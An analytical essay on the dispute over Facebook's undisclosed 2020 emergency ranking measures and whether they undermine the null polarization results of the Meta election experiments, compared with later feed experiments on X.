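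The "untrustworthy" label at the center of the feed dispute rests on the published verdicts of outside fact-checkers, which reduces its dependence on Meta's judgment. The supplement lists it among the categories that the academics proposed or adapted from earlier research. Meta still had some influence over the label because Facebook did not send politicians' posts to the fact-checkers. The lead academics never received the list of exempt pages, so they could not tell how much false content the exemption left unrated.

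The complaint about the emergency measures is harder to answer. Bagchi and colleagues had already made it about the feed paper, and its authors' published replies do not rebut it. The word "intentionally" adds little, since a company is unlikely to change its algorithm by accident for a month. The stated purpose was also to slow harmful content, not to reduce polarization as the reply claims. The word "original" is an important qualification, because the December 2024 paper describes the measures at length in its timeline. Its lead authors deserve credit for this, and it shows that academics could inform readers about the measures without Meta's help.

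Isabelle Freiling, one of the three authors who started the exchange, later took a milder tone. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, write that they do not mean to criticize the academics, who took steps to limit Meta's influence. They are concerned that Meta's exclusive control of the data left others little opportunity to replicate the work, a view close to that of González-Bailón and Lazer.

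### What would fix it

Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms consistently and independent researchers to be able to audit them. They say the European Union's Digital Services Act, which is in force, and the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in the United States could help if governments enforced them properly. They also warn that access to data has been getting worse. When they wrote, Facebook had not updated the URLs dataset since 2022, so nobody could have used it to run the same check on the 2024 campaign.

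Article 40 of the DSA comes closest to providing what the feed experiment lacked. Heiss and Freiling explain that it requires very large platforms to give approved researchers internal data, including information on how their algorithms select content and how the companies test them. So far, many platforms have interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly and have rejected or delayed applications without clear justification. The law also covers only the EU, and the 2020 experiment took place in the United States.

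A right to request data is useful only to researchers who know what to ask for. Graham proposes making platforms report changes to their algorithms in real time, which would address the problem more directly. Meta would presumably object that this helps people evade its rules. Publishing a dated log of ranking changes a few months late, without the keywords or thresholds, would avoid most of that risk. Guess and colleagues could also have learned from such a log, well before their paper went to press, which feeds their control group had seen.

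## What the dispute means for the null results on political attitudes

Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw on Facebook but did not measure their political attitudes. Their letter addresses the attitude results only by suggesting that, if other outcomes in the experiment correlate with exposure to untrustworthy sources, the emergency measures may explain some of those outcomes too. The 2023 paper's broadest conclusion, that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarization, rests on the attitude results, so it matters whether the measures could have produced them.

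### From exposure to attitudes

The measures could have hidden an effect only if Facebook's ordinary ranked feed polarizes people more than a chronological feed does, and does so through content that the measures removed.

The emergency measures are unlikely to have hidden an effect on polarization by reducing untrustworthy news. The ranked feed already contained less of it than the chronological feed, and the measures widened the gap. If such posts polarize people, the chronological group should have ended up more polarized than the control group, which used the ranked feed. The surveys detected no such difference.

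The null results could reflect two effects that cancelled out, but that would take a coincidence. The chronological feed also cut uncivil posts by 43%, which may have calmed people about as much as the extra untrustworthy posts inflamed them. On a rough estimate that uses the critics' own dates, the emergency measures lowered the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed from about 3.0% to 2.6%, compared with about 4.4% in the chronological feed. If attitudes respond in proportion to that share, and the 0.4-point reduction hid an effect, then the 1.8-point gap between the feeds produced an effect more than four times as large in the opposite direction, and the chronological feed's other differences happened to offset it almost exactly.

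Hate speech is a better candidate. The ranked feed contained more uncivil posts than the chronological one, so Facebook's proportional demotion of hate speech should have made the two groups' feeds more alike, which could make an effect disappear. Bagchi and colleagues' data cover links to news sites, so they can't show how much hate speech the demotion removed. But the demotion can't have come close to eliminating the gap in incivility, because the 43% difference remained over the experiment as a whole.

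Political news on Facebook is also a small part of what people see. Andrew Guess told Grossmann (2023), in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, that it made up about 6% of people's feeds, and that Facebook is only a fraction of what people read, watch and hear. He added that the switch to a chronological feed changed many things at once, and that the net effect was hard to predict. The average effect can also be small even when the effect is strong for the few people who see a great deal of untrustworthy content, and the emergency measures may have changed their feeds the most.

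The survey dates offer a way to check whether the NEQ change, in which Facebook demoted low-quality publishers, hid an effect on political attitudes. If the feed experiment used the same calendar as its sister experiment, its first post-election survey opened on 4 November, three days before the change began. People who answered in those three days had spent six weeks with a feed it had not affected. If the change did hide an effect, the two groups should differ more in these early answers than in the December ones.

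Even if the emergency measures did not hide an effect, "no detectable effect over three months" is a much narrower finding than "algorithms do not polarize". Many participants had used Facebook for a decade or more before the experiment. Those with the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked, which Iyer lists among the paper's explanations for the null result. Facebook also uses algorithms to recommend friends, pages and groups, and the experiment did not change these. Messing pointed out in a letter to *Science* that such recommendations may polarize the network of people and sources from which the feed draws.

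### The project's other experiments

Four more experiments from the same project tested for changes in attitudes during the 2020 campaign. The emergency measures affected these experiments to very different degrees.

| Change for the treatment group | Treatment period (2020) | Days with the NEQ change on | Treatment group's feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 24 Sep to 23 Dec | 33 | Chronological |
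| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 24 Sep to 23 Dec | 33 | Ranked |
| No reshared posts | Three months, apparently the same | 33 | Ranked |
| Facebook account deactivated | 30 Sep to 3 Nov | 0 | None |
| No political ads | Six weeks before the election | 0 | Ranked |

Nyhan and colleagues demoted all posts from friends, pages and groups whose predicted politics matched the participant's, whether or not the posts were political. Among 23,377 users, the share of the feed from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from opposing sources rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share from sources in the middle rose even more. The team found no detectable effect on any of the eight main attitude measures and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

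The emergency measures were running during this experiment, but both groups had a ranked feed, so any demotion applied to both. This null result is therefore much less vulnerable to the critics' objection than the one in the feed experiment. The measures could still have weakened the test by removing inflammatory posts from everyone's feed, leaving less for the treatment to remove. They do not seem to have disturbed what the experiment manipulated, since the control group's daily share of like-minded content stayed roughly flat from September to December.

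The reshares experiment removed from participants' feeds every post that a friend, page or group had passed on from someone else. Participants saw less political news and less untrustworthy content. Their polarization did not change significantly, but their knowledge of recent news declined. Guess told Grossmann that most political news on Facebook arrives through reshares, and that more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. The drop in knowledge helps in interpreting the null results because it shows that the surveys could detect a change.

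These two experiments are not fully independent of the feed experiment. Iyer gives the same control-group shares of like-minded and opposing content, to the decimal, for the reshares and feed experiments, and Nyhan and colleagues report the same figures. The three experiments therefore almost certainly shared a control group. Anything unusual about the ranked feed that autumn would be present in all three, so their null results are weaker evidence than three independent null results would be.

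The deactivation experiment avoids most of this problem. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Meta reopened the six-week group's accounts on 4 November, and the main survey began the same day. Meta's post-election emergency measures could have affected the results only through what people saw between returning to Facebook and answering the survey.

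Leaving Facebook made people less politically active, mostly online, and worse at recognizing recent news events. Effects on polarization were close to zero. Affective polarization fell by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, which was not significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues note that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Taken at face value, the estimate means that five weeks without Facebook reversed about a year and a half of that growth, but the data are also compatible with almost no effect or with one twice as large. Deactivation may also have reduced votes for Trump, with an effect equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Biden, but this result did not meet the significance threshold the team had set in advance.

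The NEQ change can't explain why deactivation had so little effect on polarization. But several ranking measures were already running in October, so the experiment measured the effect of leaving Facebook during an unusually strict period.

The last of the four is Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. The team studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed political ads from some participants' feeds. They detected no effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout or views of the candidates, among Democrats or Republicans. Most presidential ads targeted a party's own supporters, often to raise money, so they may have reached few people whose views they could change. The October demotions applied to ordinary posts, so they probably made little difference to a test of ads.

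### What Meta and the researchers said the results meant

Meta presented the first four papers as good news. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. He also conceded that such questions "are not fully settled". Graham later criticized the phrase "no detectable impact", but Clegg used it in this post to describe the like-minded experiment, where it is accurate. His wider claim about polarization is weaker, because it depends heavily on the word "alone" and because three months of changes to some users' feeds can't show what those features did over the previous decade.

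Nyhan and colleagues are more careful about the limits of their study. They write that their design can't capture cumulative effects over years, that results may differ in other countries, and that persuasion is especially hard during a contentious presidential election. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and they warn that increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them. They still conclude that the findings "challenge popular narratives" that blame echo chambers for the problems of American democracy. That conclusion is fair if the narrative is that showing people less like-minded content would quickly help.

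The paper's list of limitations does not mention the emergency measures. Its methods section even states that the control group's feed "was not systematically altered", although Facebook, unlike the researchers, did systematically alter it.

Bagchi and colleagues write in their letter that others took the feed experiment to mean that algorithms have little effect on exposure to problematic content. They single out *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), which Nyhan also co-wrote, for over-reading the experiment in this way. Their criticism of the article is about half right.

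Budak and colleagues describe the experiment correctly. They call the exposure results "mixed" and report no measurable effect on attitudes over three months. They acknowledge that a longer intervention might have different results, and say that none of the evidence shows that algorithmic effects "do not, or cannot, exist".

But they cite the experiment in a section on how people exaggerate the effects of algorithms, where they write that nobody has established large algorithmic effects on people's information diets. That claim is hard to reconcile with the large relative changes in untrustworthy and uncivil content that the experiment found. One can call those effects small because the starting shares were small, and the article's main argument is about low average exposure. It is still odd to cite the experiment as evidence that feeds mostly reflect what users choose. The emergency measures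 weaken that inference further, since some of the low exposure in the ranked feed came from Facebook's temporary decisions, not from users' preferences.

### How long a result from 2020 stays useful

Two months before the letter appeared, the political scientist Kevin Munger raised a more basic objection. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, he calls the 2020 experiments beautiful but argues that knowledge about social media goes out of date quickly because the platforms change quickly. Scientists normally test whether a result carries over to a new setting by repeating the study. Nobody can repeat these experiments, because Meta is unlikely to cooperate again and the Facebook and Instagram of 2020 no longer exist.

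Munger is impatient with the papers' caveats. He paraphrases the feed experiment's caveat about other ranking systems as "our results might have been different if we had run a different experiment." He also objects to the hope stated at the end of the deactivation paper that it can "constrain the discussion" of social media and democracy, and asks what people were saying before that they can no longer say.

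Allcott and colleagues already caution readers about applying the results to other years and other users, but they think the results can "inform readers' priors" about the last weeks of a major national election. Munger accepts that some updating of this kind is unavoidable, but he complains that the papers apply enormous rigor to the estimate and almost none to how far it should change anyone's beliefs.

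The reply is correct but incomplete. Someone who thought in 2020 that a return to chronological order would noticeably reduce partisan hostility within three months should now think it less likely, even if Facebook has changed. The experiments partly measured how resistant political attitudes are to change, and that resistance probably shifts more slowly than a ranking algorithm. But the year clearly matters. An earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterms, found that leaving Facebook reduced polarization on policy issues by 0.10 standard deviations, while the 2020 experiment could rule out an effect of even 0.04. Allcott and colleagues suggest that during a presidential campaign, people get political information from many sources, whether or not they are on Facebook.

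The undisclosed measures matter here too. They probably didn't create the nulls, but they make a dated result harder to carry forward.

The emergency measures look modest next to Facebook's later changes. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) tracked 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations from 2016 to February 2025. Reactions to these posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the publishers had not posted less. Over the same period, reactions rose for a comparison set of 21 pages run by organizations such as sports leagues, shops and restaurants. The likely cause of the fall is Meta's decision to rank news and politics lower in the feed, which hit low-quality sources especially hard. Meta reversed that policy in January 2025, and reactions to news rose again, most of all for low-quality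 outlets.

Reactions are only a proxy for views, so the 78% can't be compared directly with the 24% in the critics' letter. Even if someone corrected the 2020 experiment perfectly for the emergency measures, the result would describe the ordinary ranked feed of autumn 2020, which Facebook replaced long ago.

### Newer experiments on X

Two field experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have since found that feed ranking can change political attitudes. Neither needed the company's cooperation.

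In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved flagged posts down the feeds of some of the 1,256 participants, inserted extra flagged posts into the feeds of others, and left the control groups' feeds unchanged.

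In a 2025 *Science* study of X by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling. Both results were only narrowly significant, with p-values just under 0.04, but short surveys inside the feed gave similar or larger effects. Most participants noticed no impact on their experience of X.

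Sample size doesn't explain why Nyhan and colleagues found nothing comparable to Piccardi and colleagues' result. At the growth rate that Allcott and colleagues cite, affective polarization rises by about 0.06 standard deviations in three years, and the like-minded experiment could detect an effect of 0.019. This conversion is rough because the studies measured partisan feeling differently. A referee of Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, an experiment on Bluesky, cited 0.03 to 0.06 as one of the larger effects in this literature, so Piccardi and colleagues' result is at the high end but not implausible.

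The choice of content is a more likely explanation. The 2020 treatments were imprecise. A chronological feed removes some incivility but adds political and untrustworthy posts, and demoting like-minded sources mostly removes posts that aren't political. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to polarize people, which made up 10.6% of the average feed among users whom the team had screened for seeing politics on X. Their results also lend some support to Nyhan's worry about asymmetry, because pushing down an average of 85 hostile posts a day had about as large an effect as adding 11.

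The second experiment is closer to the one on Facebook. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 users to spend about seven weeks of summer 2023 on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm on as well as off.

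Switching the algorithmic feed off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Facebook experiment. Switching it on moved opinions to the right by about 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index of policy priorities and views on current events, including the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. Neither change altered affective polarization or party loyalty.

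Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. X's algorithm promoted conservative activists, users began following them, and they kept seeing those accounts after a return to chronological order. If Facebook works similarly, the 2020 experiment began after ranking had already helped to shape people's networks, and the chronological feed drew on the same friends, pages and groups. That would explain the null results even if the emergency measures played no part. The finding that 48.1% of Facebook's chronological feed still came from like-minded sources offers some support for this explanation.

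It remains a hypothesis for Facebook. X's algorithm inserts posts from accounts that users don't follow, so it has more chances to introduce them to new accounts than a feed built mainly from existing connections. The effect of switching the algorithm on was also measured in only about 1,200 people, who had chosen the chronological feed themselves. Reweighting them to match the other users' demographics did not change the result, but they may differ from those users in ways the survey did not measure.

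Running a study independently of the platform does not by itself solve the problem that Bagchi and colleagues raised. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a company can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing, and their comparison is as vulnerable to this as the Facebook comparison was. Piccardi and colleagues' design is less vulnerable because their extension reorders whatever X delivers. If the company altered its ranking halfway through the week, the treatment and control groups would both get the altered feed.
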